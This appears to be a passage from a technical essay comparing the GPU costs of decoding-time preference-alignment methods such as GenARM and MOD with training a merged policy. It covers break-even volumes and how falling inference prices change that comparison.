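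Some operators cannot train the base model, however many requests they serve, because they lack the right to train it or access to its parameters. However, decoding methods that adjust the probability of every token need access to those probabilities. If a provider returns only finished text, the operator can use best-of-$n$ but not GenARM or PARM.

An overnight job can take twice as long without causing problems, but decoding-time methods still use more GPU time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that interruptible GPUs, which suit such jobs, cost 50% to 70% less than regular ones, but a merged policy could run on them too. Decoding-time methods do cost less if the job is small and runs only once. For example, 10,000 summaries of 60 tokens each come to 600,000 tokens, slightly below the lowest estimate of the break-even volume between MOD and MORLHF.

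If a GPU handles one conversation at a time, running three adapter branches instead of one policy takes only about 7% longer per token. The extra time would then use up a training saving of 12.34 GPU-hours after 189 hours of generation, compared with 21 hours at the ratio *MATO* measured. If the operator has already paid for the GPU and has no other use for it, the extra time costs little more than electricity. But the same idle GPU could train a conditioned policy overnight, also at very little cost, and that would leave more capacity for busy periods.

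### Will cheaper inference solve the problem?

If inference prices fall across the board, the overhead shrinks in absolute terms, but the same method remains cheaper per token, by the same factor.

Running the two adapter branches on a full H100 takes about 0.0002 GPU-seconds more per token than running a merged policy. At $1.20 per GPU-hour, this adds 7 cents per million tokens. A service that generates a million tokens a day would pay an extra $25 a year, which is too little to justify much engineering work. At a billion tokens a day, the extra cost would be about $25,000 a year. If the price of a GPU-hour fell by 90%, both amounts would too, but mixing would still need twice as many GPUs as merging.

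How falling costs affect the break-even volume depends on which costs fall. A lower price per GPU-hour reduces training and generation costs by the same proportion, so the break-even volume stays the same. If better software makes both methods generate text ten times as fast without speeding up training, the break-even volume rises tenfold. A service whose traffic also grows tenfold would still reach that volume on the same day.

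Decoding-time methods save less when training takes less compute. Shi and colleagues used three GPUs for 18 hours to train models with reinforcement learning, and two GPUs for 3 hours to train them with DPO or its multi-objective version, MODPO. If these figures are per model, training eleven models instead of two takes an extra 486 GPU-hours with reinforcement learning but only 54 with DPO. If mixing doubles the GPU time per token, it would cancel the first saving after 972 GPU-hours of generation and the second after 108.

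Some improvements, including speculative decoding, adapter branches and larger batches, change the cost ratio between methods. An operator should therefore recalculate the ratio after a major change to the serving system, even if the price per token has fallen.
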